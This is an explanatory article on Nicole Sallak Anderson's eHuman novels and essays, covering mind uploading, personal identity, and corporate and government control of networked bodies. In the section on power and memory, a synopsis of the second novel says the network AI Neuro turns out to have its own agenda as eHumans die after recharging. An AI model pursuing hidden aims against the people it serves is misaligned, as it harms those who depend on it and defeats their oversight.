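# Nicole Sallak Anderson's fiction and essays on AI, consciousness and posthuman futures

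## The author, the eHuman novels and the essays

Nicole Sallak Anderson is an American novelist, essayist and former software engineer. Her eHuman trilogy is set in and after 2242, when nearly everyone has replaced their biological body with a machine one and a single computer network keeps the machine bodies running. She has also written essays, beginning in 2013, about what people might give up for such a life and who would profit from selling it to them.

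Anderson's fiction and essays both use the vocabulary of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging and death. Chris T. Armstrong, a self-described "serious transhumanist", says the movement's first goal is to live as long as possible and eventually move consciousness into something sturdier than flesh. A posthuman is a being descended from humans but changed so much that it may no longer be human. Armstrong (2013), in *Book Review*, hopes to keep whichever human qualities people choose to keep, and so prefers the word "post-biological" to "posthuman". Anderson is less confident about what would survive the change. In *Can You Teach a Computer Common Sense?* (2014), a two-part post on her blog, she wonders whether her two main characters are still human and admits that she wants them to be.

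The singularity usually means a predicted point at which technology, most likely AI, transforms human life beyond recognition. Anderson often uses the word more loosely to mean the merging of people with machines. She describes the machine bodies in her novels as one of many possible "singularity solutions", and an anti-aging implant would be another.

### From network security to fiction

Anderson wrote as a child and wanted to make a living from writing. In the interview *Nicole Sallak Anderson, author of eHuman Dawn* (2014), she recalled that when she applied to college at 18, her father told her he would not pay for a degree in journalism or the arts. She chose computer science because coding was her other love, and earned her degree at Purdue University in 1994, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography, *Nicole Sallak Anderson*. She then developed encryption and network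 security software. Her first assignment as a lead engineer was maintenance, tracking down faults in a product that customers were already using. She was also chief technology officer of a small Silicon Valley startup, according to BookLife's author profile, *Nicole Sallak Anderson*.

She came back to writing in about 2004, at first to manage stress. The idea for the first eHuman novel came from a dream in 2010 or 2011, in which she lived in an android body that had to recharge on the network. The government was shutting down the electrical grid to flush out terrorists, and there was chaos in the streets. The dream already contained most of the novel's plot, with a body that cannot survive off the network and an authority that can cut its power.

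The first draft took three months and the editing another two years. Anderson hired a writing coach and an editor, and learned how to pitch to agents at a conference in San Rafael, according to a local profile, *Santa Cruz News Features Nicole Sallak-Anderson's eHuman Dawn* (2013). The manuscript that finally interested an agent was the one that drew on her knowledge of networks, encryption and data processing, and she concluded that her father had been right about the degree.

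*eHuman Dawn* went on sale on Amazon on November 27, 2013, according to Anderson's blog post *Celebrating the Holidays...Forever* (2013). That same day, she finished the draft of a different novel for National Novel Writing Month, an annual challenge to write a book in thirty days. Her arrangement with her publisher, Story Merchant Books, was somewhere between self-publishing and traditional publishing. She kept full control of the content and had help from an editor and staff. The book came out first in electronic form because she did not want to wait for print. The listing above Klausner's (2014) review, *eHuman Dawn*, gives a date of March 26, 2014, and a price of $14.95, probably for the paperback.

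### The world of the novels

In Anderson's fictional 2242, no one dies of natural causes or gives birth. People live as eHumans, each a human consciousness running in an ageless body of metal, plastic and fiber optics. An eHuman never eats, drinks or falls ill, and can run for days without rest, but has to recharge.

In *eHuman Dawn*, to Jump is to leave the biological body for an eHuman one, and the Great Shift is the period in which most of humanity did so. The hero, Adam Winter, has spent nearly two hundred years in his eHuman body, which puts the Great Shift around the middle of the twenty-first century. The characters also use "Jump" for a later step. An unhappy eHuman can move to a new body and begin a fresh life, but loses all memory of the old one. *Bestseller's World Reviews Nicole Sallak Anderson's eHuman Dawn* (Barabas, 2014) explains that Adam has never Jumped in this second sense.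 He thinks of the restart as a kind of death, and has watched one companion after another choose it.

Everything in this world, including people, is a device on Neuro, the networked operating system that organizes eHuman life. Neuro is an AI, and Anderson describes eHumans as a blend of AI and their own consciousness. Users control Neuro by thought, but software on the network also helps produce and control what eHumans think and remember. A hacker named Alrisha tells another character that a small app has probably erased their memory of the last few days, and that eHuman software is easy to manipulate.

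Barabas presents the Great Shift as an answer to disease, famine and overpopulation, made possible when scientists found a way to store a person's "life essence" in an artificial body. In *Which Side Are You On?*, written in December 2013, Anderson explains that big business led the Great Shift to make a great deal of money, and that government went along because a networked population is easy to control. The two accounts are compatible, since business could profit from selling the Jump while it solved those problems.

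A World Government rules this society. It continuously watches citizens and shapes their thoughts, and most eHumans don't know that they live under totalitarian rule. Rosario Donahi is its official head, but she answers to Edgar Prince, known as "King", and has the backing of a body called Guardian Enterprises. An underground movement called the Resistance opposes them. Its members are eHumans who no longer want the network to control their thoughts and desires.

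### The plots, and two versions of the first book

*eHuman Dawn* opens after Miranda Valentine has left Adam, her companion of almost fifty years. Adam, a popular journalist who hosts a newsreel in New Omaha, in the North American Province, soon learns that the World Government has begun cutting power to whole cities to crush the Resistance. Blackouts kill eHumans, so these cuts amount to mass murder. Chengdu and New Chelyabinsk have already lost power, and New Omaha is also on the list.

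Adam falls in with the Resistance and its leaders, Origen and Dawn, the first eHuman created. Dawn reveals a secret about the past that she and Adam share, and the Resistance hopes to use it to take control of Neuro and bring down the government. Adam therefore has to find out who he was before the Great Shift. Anderson has called the book a love story at heart.

The trilogy now on sale consists of *Bootstrap*, *Quantium* and *Reboot*, and no longer includes the title *eHuman Dawn*. The description of the first volume in BookLife's *eHumanity* repeats much of the wording of the 2013 blurb, including the opening question about whether the reader is ready to Jump, but the main character and part of the plot are different.

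| | *eHuman Dawn* (2013 blurb) | *eHumanity: Bootstrap* (BookLife) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead character | Adam Winter | Dawn, the first eHuman |
| What the lead discovers | The World Government is cutting power to cities, and Adam's is on the list | The world order that Dawn helped to found is a cage |
| Route to victory | A secret in Adam and Dawn's shared past | A code carried by Elijah Prince, Dawn's forgotten creator and former lover |
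| What is at stake | The powering down of eHumanity | The powering down of eHumanity |

So much overlap suggests that *Bootstrap* is a reworked *eHuman Dawn*, although BookLife's description does not mention the earlier title. The change of lead also fits what Anderson told an interviewer in 2014, when the blurb still presented Adam as the lead. She said she had named the book after its main character, Dawn. The change does alter the lead's moral position, since Adam is a citizen who finds out what his rulers are doing, while Dawn helped build the system she now has to break. Elijah Prince may well be the man Adam was before the Great Shift. That would explain the shared secret, Adam's lost identity and the "inheritance" he must claim in the 2013 blurb, but neither blurb confirms it.

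Anderson planned a trilogy from the start. She had finished a first draft of the sequel by June 2014 and hoped to publish it in early 2015. *Quantium* is the middle volume of the current series. When the third book opens, a new Collaborative Government is running eHumanity, so the old regime must fall at the end of the first book or during the second.

In the final volume, *Reboot*, Dawn, Adam and Origen reverse the Jump by choosing to return to the flesh, according to the publisher's summary (Anderson, 2024). They settle in Dynamica, a stronghold of people who refused to Jump during the Great Shift and who call themselves the Peoples of the AMMA. The Peoples have guarded a secret for a century and now want to live openly. The Collaborative Government wants to integrate them so that machine and flesh can coexist in a society built on freedom of choice. Edgar Prince opposes this and stirs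 up hatred between the two populations. His former wife, Atienne, must remind him of his past in the hope that he will let go of his need to control the future.

This ending is gentler than the first book's premise might lead a reader to expect. The Resistance set out to seize Neuro, but according to the summary of *Reboot*, Neuro still has its own people, and the new government wants both their way of living and life in a biological body to be open to anyone.

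"The Birth of the Dawn", a shorter piece that belongs with the novels, appeared in 2015 in the Lifeboat Foundation's anthology *Visions of the Future*, according to Author Wars' catalog entry, *The Birth of the Dawn*. The piece's title suggests that it describes how the first eHuman came to exist.

Most of Anderson's other books are not about machines. *The Song of the King's Heart* is a trilogy about the last native pharaoh of Egypt, and *It Takes Two* is a contemporary romance involving tango. Abbey's also stocks her *Blood and Chaos*, and Bookswagon's *Nicole Sallak Anderson* lists *Civilization's End*, dated October 2021. In August 2020 a wildfire destroyed her home in the Santa Cruz Mountains, and she wrote a memoir, *Wildfire*, about the following year. In *Rebuilding from a Wildfire*, Waldman (2023) interviewed her about the loss and her family's move into tiny houses.

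### Where the essays appeared

Most of the early essays came out on a blog named after the first novel. They tend to start with a news story or film and then relate it to the eHuman world. One begins in a supermarket checkout line, where Anderson saw a *Time* cover about whether Google could solve death. Another responds to reports that the US National Security Agency had been spying on players of online games. A third starts from *Her*, the 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an operating system. In January 2014 Anderson listed the blog's subjects as science, computing, artificial intelligence, singularity, transhumanism, big data, internet privacy and human consciousness, and invited independent authors and filmmakers to submit work for review.

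The posts served partly as publicity for the novel, and several end by referring the reader to it. Anderson also speaks in her own voice in them, so they are better evidence of her opinions than anything a character says. For example, the first part of *Can You Teach a Computer Common Sense?* opens with Alrisha's remark about erasing memories, and Anderson then asks whether AI can be any wiser than the engineers who write it.

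The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, lists about fifteen of her articles. Some are the blog posts from late 2013 and early 2014. Others include "It's Not My Fault: The Reality of Group Evil" and "Dancing With Myself: Can Humans Truly Fall in Love with an Operating System?" The foundation also lists the same biography under its *Advisory Board*.

One item on that list, Anderson's review of *The Transhumanist Wager*, is easy to misattribute because Armstrong's piece on the same book has almost the same title. The book is Zoltan Istvan's novel about a war between transhumanists and the governments that persecute them. Armstrong's piece appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which describes its outlook as "technoprogressive." IEET's *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024) defines this as the belief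 that technological progress can help people so long as the technologies are safe and fairly distributed. Anderson's essays are also concerned with distribution, but neither the Lifeboat biography nor BookLife's profile mentions her holding a position at the institute.

She published her later essays on the platform Medium, on subjects ranging from AI and Zen to direct democracy. One about the loneliness of modern parenting became a top-twenty story there. Her Substack newsletter, "A Bedroom with the Bees", is about the wildfire and life in a tiny house.

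### Reception

There are few independent reviews of the novels. The two fullest, both favorable, date from the summer of 2014, when only *eHuman Dawn* was in print. Timea Barabas places the book in the tradition of George Orwell's *1984* and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, as a utopia that turns out to be a dystopia. She finds its world skillfully constructed and credits Anderson's background in computer science. She also notes that this civilization is fragile despite its technology, because its immortality depends on the electricity supply.

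Harriet Klausner calls the novel a "character driven science fiction morality tale" about what defines a human being. Her one complaint is that the action starts slowly, with the mass murder happening out of the reader's sight. Neither reviewer asks whether the technology could work, or whether a person who Jumped would still be the same person.

The *Santa Cruz News* piece is a profile rather than a review, and it recommends the book as a holiday gift. Its one point of literary criticism is that Anderson brings a female voice to a field that largely lacks one. The later volumes have drawn less notice, and the audiobook of *Reboot* had no listener reviews on Audible's British site.

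## Moving a mind into a machine body

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer or copying of a person's mind from a brain to a machine. In WNYC Studios' *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology*, the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn describes becoming obsessed with transhumanism after leaving Bible school, when there was great excitement about uploading minds to computers and perhaps living forever. The people in Anderson's novels have done something similar, but their minds live in walking, humanoid bodies. Anderson's *In Defense of the Senses* suggests picturing Data, the android from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, with a human consciousness operating him.

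The same essay mentions a real project, the 2045 Initiative, which planned to transfer personalities into avatars by 2030 and into hologram-like bodies by 2045. Anderson thought immortality was "many, many decades away". In 2024, the FlyWire project published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

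### The argument for the Jump

A Jump is a way to stay alive only if an argument like this one works:

1. A person is their consciousness.
2. Consciousness can run in a synthetic body.
3. So a person whose consciousness moves into a synthetic body survives.

Anderson comes close to making the first claim in her own voice. In the blog post *Practicing Discipline in Scientific Endeavor* (2015), she writes that some part of each human makes decisions and is gone at death. Readers can call it consciousness, soul or spirit, or "the Lux", as her novels do. She calls it "the part we hope to download into computers someday" and treats it as separate from memory and just as important.

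Adam Winter refuses to restart in a new body. According to Barabas, he argues that true immortality lies in memory. When one of his companions restarts, the Lux presumably reaches the new body but the memories don't. The companion is still alive if the Lux is the person, but if Adam is right, the companion has died and a stranger has taken their place.

In *Mindfulness and Shamelessness* (2015), Anderson compares the brain to hardware and the self, with its emotions, thoughts and desires, to software. She meant this as advice about preparing for a future of networked minds, and said she was not talking about uploading. Taken literally, though, the comparison makes uploading sound easy, since software runs on any suitable machine. The philosopher Susan Schneider, who discussed machine consciousness on the podcast episode *Artificial You*, rejects the literal comparison in a 2019 book with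 the same title. She argues that a mind is a particular thing in a particular place, while a program is abstract, like an equation, and can run on many machines at once. Schneider also uses Data as her example. If he copied his program to another computer just before his enemies destroyed him, it is far from clear that he would survive.

The best-known defense of the second claim comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) and earlier work. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so the person's behavior never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish with the replacement of one neuron, which seems arbitrary, or fade slowly while the person kept insisting that colors looked as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible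 and concludes that a machine with the brain's organization would be conscious. Not everyone shares his judgment of what is plausible. The philosopher John Searle replied to arguments of this general kind that simulating a mind on a computer doesn't create one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

A machine might also be conscious in an unfamiliar way. Holm Bodin (2026), in *Artificial consciousness*, reports the view of Kathinka Evers, a philosopher at Uppsala University, that artificial systems differ greatly from animals in substance, structure and function, so any sentience they had might be very unlike ours and hard to detect. Evers is discussing artificial minds, and the difference might be smaller for an uploaded human, who would start out with a human's mental organization. Detection would still be a problem, because an eHuman with a copied memory and way of speaking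 would say "I'm still here" whether or not it felt anything.

### If the old body wakes up

Suppose Adam Jumps and the eHuman opens its eyes with all his memories, but then the biological body on the next table wakes up too. Both remember the same childhood and expect to go home to the same companion. They could disagree with each other, so they are now two people and can't both be the one man who lay down. The biological man seems to have the better claim to being Adam, since he was only scanned. If the technicians offered to kill him painlessly because he was already safe in the machine, he would have good reason to refuse.

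An ordinary Jump may work the way a computer moves a file to another disk, by copying it and then deleting the original. If so, the only thing that went wrong in Adam's case was the deletion. Chalmers sets out the worrying version of this reasoning, in which the original person dies when the brain is destroyed. If the original survives, the upload is not the original person, and destroying the original brain shouldn't turn the upload into that person.

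One solution is the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that a person continues as whoever resembles and follows from them most closely. The eHuman is then Adam if the old body dies, but someone else if the old body wakes. On this view Adam survives an ordinary Jump, but his survival in the machine oddly depends on what happens to a different body.

Chalmers also gives a hopeful argument, in which surgeons replace one percent of a man's brain each month. No single month seems to kill him, yet after a hundred months his brain is entirely artificial. Chalmers doesn't claim to know which argument is right, but says he would be happy to upload gradually. This would not reassure people in the novels much if the Jump moves them from one body to another in a single step.

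In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that records the state of every cell in a traveler's body, destroys the body, and sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter. In a second version, the scanner leaves the traveler alive but damages his heart, so he has only a few days left, during which he can talk to his replica. Parfit argued that people worry too much about which of the two is the original. He thought the traveler should regard dying while his replica lives on as about as good as ordinary survival. For Parfit, what matters is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. These can continue in two people, even though one person can't be identical to both.

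Parfit admitted that he would probably never fully lose the ordinary belief that something more is at stake, and the man on the table would probably feel the same. Still, Parfit's view fits the novels well. A first Jump that preserves memory and character keeps nearly everything he cares about, but a restart that erases a life's memories destroys much of it, so on that point he would agree with Adam.

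### What the body contributes

Anderson's own doubts start from a problem she had while writing the first novel, when she found that she had lost most of the usual ways to show what a character feels. *In Defense of the Senses* explains that an eHuman who meets the girl of his dreams "still feels the same emotions" but has no racing heart or sweaty palms. Anderson then wonders whether someone without a spine can feel a chill run down it, and what sex would be like without heat, friction or climax.

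If the emotions really are the same, the eHuman has lost only their symptoms, but the psychologist William James argued in 1884 that the symptoms are most of the emotion. He asked readers to imagine a strong emotion and then subtract every bodily feeling that goes with it, and he thought only a cold, neutral state of mind would remain. If James was right, an eHuman could know that it was in danger without being afraid in the way it once was. This objection is serious for the bodies in Anderson's novels but weaker for uploading in general, because a designer could give a machine a simulated heartbeat and goosebumps.

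Anderson wouldn't miss hunger, pain or sadness, but she doubts that anyone could switch those off and keep the joys. As evidence, she says that most people who take drugs for depression or anxiety complain of losing happiness and desire as well. Emotional blunting is a known side effect of common antidepressants, although many patients don't report it. The comparison is limited because a drug acts on brain systems that evolution has linked, and the builders of an artificial mind might be able to separate them.

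Anderson also thinks a person's body matters to other people. In *Hey Humans--Robots Are NOT Better Than You!* (2015), she insists that no robot will ever smell, taste or touch like a man. The same would presumably be true of an eHuman lover, even one with a fully human mind.

In *The Web of Life* (November 2013), Anderson goes further, writing that researchers are beginning to suggest that consciousness has no central location and exists in every cell and every piece of DNA. If so, a scan of the brain alone would miss part of the person. But she names none of these researchers, and ordinary evidence suggests otherwise. People lose limbs and receive donated kidneys without becoming someone else, while damage to a small area of the brain can end consciousness.

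The idea wouldn't rule out uploading either. Parfit's imaginary scanner already records every cell. The harder job would be building a metal and plastic body that did what the cells had done. Anderson doesn't draw any conclusion about uploading in the essay. She then compares the body's communication system to the internet, where data also has no central location. That comparison arguably helps the case for a transfer, since data on the internet moves between machines all the time.

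### Whether an eHuman is still human

In *Can You Teach a Computer Common Sense?*, Anderson quotes the computer scientist David Gelernter's attack on Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who predicts that people will merge with machines. Gelernter accuses Kurzweil of longing for the death of mankind. He argues that a man who lives forever and consists mainly of semiconductors is no more a man than one with steel skin, a nuclear reactor for a stomach and an IQ of 10,000: "In fact we have no idea what he would be." Anderson says "this exact thought" came to her repeatedly while she wrote about Adam and Dawn.

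Gelernter's objection is separate from the puzzle about the old body waking up. Adam might be the same person he was before the Great Shift but no longer a human being, much as a frog is the same animal it was as a tadpole but no longer a tadpole. Armstrong, the transhumanist who prefers the word "post-biological", could accept that without much distress. Gelernter also doesn't explain how much replacement is too much. A person with a pacemaker and an artificial hip is plainly human, and Gelernter's example is at the opposite extreme.

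Anderson worries for a different reason. The eHumans' needs and desires are "completely under the control of the scientists who created them", and she asks whether that is a real human existence. The same worry would apply to someone with an ordinary body and an implant that controlled their desires, but not to an eHuman free of such control. By 2015 she seemed more relaxed about what bodies are made of. In *Mindfulness and Shamelessness* she predicts that "the new human race" will blend biology with machine, and that prejudice will develop between people who enhance themselves and people who don't.

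### Love, children and holidays without death

*Sex in the eHuman City*, from December 2013, is about what would happen to relationships if the technology worked. Anderson began *eHuman Dawn* with a breakup because she considers sexuality central to being human, and she complains that websites about machine immortality rarely mention it. "Till death do us part" makes little sense for people who never die. She observes that half of Western marriages end in divorce, so being together forever would be romantic for some couples and torture for others.

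Her novel complicates this a little. As Adam understands it, his relationships do still end in death, but now one partner chooses the date.

She also considers a milder technology, an implant that people get at thirty to stop aging. They keep their bodies and can still have children, so the population grows. Population growth isn't a problem in the novels because eHumans can't reproduce.

Ending death wouldn't require ending birth if couples had fewer children. If eight billion people never died and every couple had two children, each generation would add another eight billion, without end. If every couple had only one, the next generation would be four billion, then two billion, then one, and the total would never pass sixteen billion. Children would still become very rare. The tenth new generation would number about eight million, on a planet with nearly sixteen billion adults.

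*Celebrating the Holidays...Forever* is about family rituals. At Thanksgiving dinner in 2013, Anderson wondered whether immortal people would come back to the same parents and siblings every year, and who would decide what their holidays were. She thinks most festivals are about birth and death, either directly or through the seasons, and guesses that immortals would celebrate something else. That may be too pessimistic about the old holidays. Her own examples include Hanukkah, which commemorates a victory, and New Year, when people make fresh commitments. Immortals could keep both, as well as festivals that mark winter.

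### The transhumanist reply

Transhumanists can answer that death takes all of this away anyway. Zoltan Istvan turns this point into a wager in *The Transhumanist Wager*, the novel that Anderson reviewed. Pascal had argued that believing in God is the safer bet. Istvan argues that anyone who loves life should want more of it and, since death may be the end of everything, should pursue scientific ways to avoid it. Among transhumanist readers, Armstrong loved the book, while Prisco, in *The Transhumanist Wager and the terrifying struggle for the future*, had mixed feelings and found that Istvan left little room for intermediate positions. In *A muscular new kid on the block* (2013), a blogger uses the novel to ask whether people should push away "every distraction" to become the best they can be. Much of what Anderson wants to protect, such as dancing, flirting and family dinners, could count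 as a distraction.

Some transhumanists also don't see certain changes as losses. Elise Bohan expects women to be "clamouring" for artificial wombs that free them from pregnancy and childbirth, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. Artificial wombs would address Anderson's worry about giving up procreation, but the children born from them would still add to the population.

The wager works better for an anti-aging implant than for a Jump, because an implant would lengthen the life of the person who made the bet. A Jump does that only if the eHuman is the same person. Otherwise, a copy gets the longer life. Most people who find the wager attractive hope to live longer themselves, though Parfit would say it hardly matters whether the eHuman is the same person or a copy.

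In her essay on sex, Anderson also asks, "Would my feelings even matter if I could be programmed to forget them?" People normally find out whether a sacrifice was worth it by asking those who made it. If software can remove regret, a contented eHuman's answer is weak evidence that the sacrifice was worth it.

In *Reboot*, Dawn, Adam and Origen choose to return to flesh, which supports what Anderson wrote about the senses in 2013 and shows that a mind in her fictional world can move in both directions. Their return can't settle whether the person survives the transfer, because it is another transfer and raises the same question. A reader who believes that the first Jump killed the original Adam can believe that the second killed the eHuman Adam too. The three characters' choice also doesn't show that everyone should choose flesh. Adam had nearly two hundred years in a machine body before he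 gave it up, and a person dying at eighty might reasonably want those years first.

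## Who owns the network that keeps people alive

Anyone who lives in a machine body, or stays young through an implant, depends on the company that supplies it. Anderson considered what this could mean in *Google Takes On Death*, a blog post from fall 2013. Google had just founded Calico, a company that studies aging, and she wondered why a search engine business would want to solve death.

Her first guess was that Google would search the human genome for a gene that causes aging and learn to switch it off. (Many genes affect how long an animal lives, but biologists know of no single gene that causes aging.) Her second guess was an implant that releases chemicals or nanobots into the blood, and adjusts the dose by monitoring things like blood pressure and white blood cells. Her argument about the implant goes like this:

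1. A company sells an implant that stops aging, and most people want one because they don't want to die.
2. The implant collects data about its user's body, and could collect other data too.
3. With billions of users, the company owns more data about humanity than anyone has ever had, and can use it or sell it.
4. A user who dislikes this can leave the company only by giving up the implant.
5. Giving up the implant means dying, so very few people leave.

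Anderson compares this with switching from Gmail to Hushmail, an encrypted email service, which takes an unhappy user an afternoon. An implant user who leaves the network loses the chance to live forever. She concludes that companies are really racing to own the network and "the application that drives everyone to become a device" on it.

### Would leaving mean dying?

Suppose a woman gets the implant at thirty and gives it up at a hundred. If it stopped her aging, she loses her immortality but has the body of a thirty-year-old and can expect to live another fifty years or so. If it only hid damage that kept building up, she could age seventy years at once. Anderson doesn't say which kind of implant she has in mind, but her argument is far stronger if it only hides the damage.

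She also assumes that a user can't keep the implant and cut ties with the company. Many pacemakers send data to a clinic through a bedside monitor, but a patient who unplugs the monitor still has a working pacemaker. An anti-aging implant could set its doses without sending data to anyone, and a law could require manufacturers to offer that option. Manufacturers might fight such a law because, in Anderson's account, the data is what could make the investment worthwhile.

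Open standards could also help. Switching email providers is easy partly because no company owns the rules for exchanging messages, so a Hushmail user can still write to friends on Gmail. If implants followed a public standard, a second company could take over the dosing without surgery.

People with diabetes have already tried something like this. In 2015, Dana Lewis and other volunteers released OpenAPS, a free design for a system that adjusts an insulin pump automatically. It relied on older Medtronic pumps that accepted wireless commands from other devices. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that an attacker could also send these pumps commands and give someone a dangerous dose, and Medtronic recalled them. An open implant would therefore also need to securely check who is sending commands, and the patient would need to control the key used for that check.

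Competition would help buyers most before the operation, when they could choose the company with the best privacy terms. Google would probably have rivals, since Altos Labs' *About* page describes a similar mission to reverse disease by rejuvenating cells. After the implant is in, changing companies might require surgery, and their current one could make its terms worse.

### What became of Calico

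Calico develops drugs and has not produced an immortality implant. For eleven years its main partner was the pharmaceutical company AbbVie, which put $1.75 billion into the work between 2013 and 2022. AbbVie decided to end the partnership in November 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *AbbVie to end Calico collab after 11-year run, plans layoffs*. Earlier that year, their drug fosigotifator failed to significantly slow the nerve disease ALS in a trial.

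The same drug may still help people with vanishing white matter disease, a very rare brain disorder with no approved treatment. In June 2026, Calico (2026) announced that the FDA had granted the drug "breakthrough therapy" status for that disease, a designation for treatments with promising early evidence. The FDA has not approved the drug. In May, Calico began working with Nexo Therapeutics on more small-molecule drugs for age-related diseases.

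Other attempts to reverse aging also differ from Anderson's implant. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes an FDA trial in which an ophthalmologist injected an experimental treatment, ER-100, into the eye of a man with glaucoma. An injection can't transmit data about its user. A company that sold a lifelong anti-aging drug would still have power over its customers, because it could raise the price. But drug patents usually last about twenty years, a short time for someone who expects to live for centuries, and after that other companies can make cheap copies.

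Anderson's prediction about data has held up better than her prediction about the device. *Biohub partners up in bid to map cells* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) says the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and his online brand, Blueprint, have come to represent the belief that people can solve aging by measuring their bodies enough. People who share that belief already have a reason to collect data about themselves, so nobody has to threaten their lives to get it.

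### When the manufacturer stops support

The best-known case of patients stranded by the maker of their implant involves the Argus II, which gave some blind people a crude form of artificial vision. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a small processor, which passed signals to electrodes on the retina. Second Sight, the California company that made the device, stopped producing it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff the next year, when it nearly went out of business.

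More than 350 people had Second Sight's implants. In 2022, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that these patients could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. One of them, Ross Doerr, couldn't get an answer from the company when his doctors wanted to give him an MRI.

In *Google Takes On Death*, the danger is a company that keeps its users forever. The Argus II patients had the opposite problem, which Anderson raises in another post, *It's Not My Fault: The Reality of Group Evil*, when she asks who will make sure that a mechanized body lasts forever. Very few companies survive for two hundred years, so an immortal customer would probably outlive the manufacturer. Patients would need something like a requirement that manufacturers hand over designs, software and spare parts before closing down, which a privacy law wouldn't provide.

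### Power and memory in the novels

The eHumans are in a much weaker position than someone with an implant, because they have no young biological body to fall back on. They have to recharge on the network, so an eHuman who leaves it could die in days rather than decades. The World Government can also cut the power to a whole city.

The descriptions of the novels suggest that eHumans receive power and data through the same connection, so the network's owner controls both. A solar panel or private generator, if an eHuman body could use one, would remove the threat of a blackout, but a hacker or an official could still alter the mind of anyone who stayed connected. To be safe from both threats, an eHuman would need a separate power supply and the ability to think and remember offline.

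Controlling memory may be more useful than unplugging cities to a government that wants to stay hidden. When it unplugs a city, people elsewhere can find out, as Adam does. If a small app deletes three days from one man's memory, he won't complain, because he doesn't know anything is missing. He could even forget that he had decided to join the Resistance.

Anderson discusses the same problem as it exists today in *Somebody's Watching Me*, another early blog post. She explains that Gmail's users are "data sets," not customers, and that the company analyzes their electronic footprints for profit. She has little sympathy for people who complain about this while posting family photographs on Facebook. Users still choose what to reveal, she argues, so there is "a buffer between the real me and the one Google knows." A networked mind would lose that buffer. The network's owner could also plant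 a desire for a product, much as autocorrect suggests a word, and the user might not be able to tell whether the desire was their own.

Google has since changed the practice Anderson criticized, announcing in 2017 that it would stop scanning Gmail messages to personalize advertisements. That shows a company can respond to pressure before its users leave in large numbers. But the decision was Google's to make, so the example doesn't answer Anderson's question about whether owners will use the technology for good "forever."

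Putting better rulers in charge of the network doesn't solve the problem in the novels, because people still can't live without it. According to the synopsis of the second book on Blackwell's website, the rebels have imprisoned Edgar Prince and his government, and Neuro's creator, Evelyn Prince, has joined them to build a free society. Then eHumans begin to die after plugging in to recharge, and Neuro turns out to have its own agenda. The main characters escape in *Reboot* by returning to flesh. They presumably become mortal again, as Anderson's implant user would by leaving Google.

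### Why business and government cooperate

In *Which Side Are You On?*, business leads the Great Shift to make a profit, and government follows to gain control. These motives can lead to a dictatorship that neither planned, because a company that wants steady revenue will build a network that customers can't leave, and a government can then use that network for its own purposes.

Reports of spying in the games *World of Warcraft* and *Second Life* prompted the post. The week the news about the National Security Agency (NSA) came out, Microsoft, Google and six other technology companies called for legal limits on government surveillance, and so did more than 500 authors. Anderson thought the companies acted out of self-interest because they feared losing orders. She quotes the writer Falguni Sheth, who argued in *Salon* that corporations and the state work together until surveillance threatens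 profits, and then fight each other for control over the public.

Anderson hoped that authors and other artists would act as a third force, because they had a stake in free expression rather than in sales or control. She wrote that an alliance between them and the companies might produce "solid protection laws" and make a networked society safer. In 2015 Congress passed a law ending the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but it left companies free to keep collecting data for themselves. Anderson's implant user would need a law that limits corporate data collection, and an alliance that includes Google is unlikely to demand one.

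### Anderson's remedies

In *It's Not My Fault*, which she wrote while working on the sequel, Anderson asks people to take responsibility for the organizations they work in, and says that halting technological progress isn't the solution. She draws on the psychiatrist Scott Peck, who argued that specialization lets each member of a group pass the moral blame to someone else. For example, an inspector on an oil rig skips an inspection because his boss told him to, the boss blames head office, and the chief executive blames the duty to stockholders. People could avoid blame for unplugging a city in the same way, since the official would only sign the order and the technician would only carry it out.

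This plausibly explains how ordinary people take part in terrible acts, but it is a weak remedy. Peck's standard is that every individual must feel responsible for the whole group, yet if one technician refuses to cut the power, the World Government can find another.

A technician who refuses could also tell the public, and Anderson defends people who do. In *The Web of Life* (2013), she calls internet whistleblowers "the canaries in our technological coal mine" and compares their work to that of the environmental group the Sierra Club. She warns that everyone will suffer if governments treat them as criminals. She doesn't propose a particular legal protection, though, or distinguish exposing a crime from publishing stolen private messages. Whistleblowing also only works if people can remember what they have heard, which eHumans might not be able to do.

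Anderson's most practical advice to individuals is to learn to code. In *Minding the Geek Gap* (2014), she recommends it for everyone over twelve, partly because they may one day need to debug their own "singularity device." Knowing how to code would be a defense against a bad implant only if the manufacturer let users see and change the software, a right she doesn't ask for.

Anderson's most specific political proposal probably dates from 2014. In *Protecting the Cultural Commons*, she compares the internet to the roughly 230 million acres of public land that Theodore Roosevelt protected as president, and calls on President Obama to create legislation preserving net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all lawful traffic alike, without slowing some sites down or charging them for faster delivery.

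A president can't pass a law alone, and Congress never passed the net neutrality law Anderson wanted. The Federal Communications Commission adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Anderson was therefore right to want legislation.

However, net neutrality would do little about Google, the company she worried about in 2013. It restrains the businesses that carry data, such as cable and phone companies, while Google's power comes mostly from the services people use once they are online. In *Toll Roads and Gated Communities*, Dean (2025) makes this criticism of the whole debate and calls Google and Facebook the real winners of the internet "land grab". In *The Open Internet is Dead. What Comes Next?*, Hendrix (2025) interviews policy researchers Mallory Knodel and Burcu Kilic, who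 argue that big technology companies have redefined the "open internet" to suit themselves.

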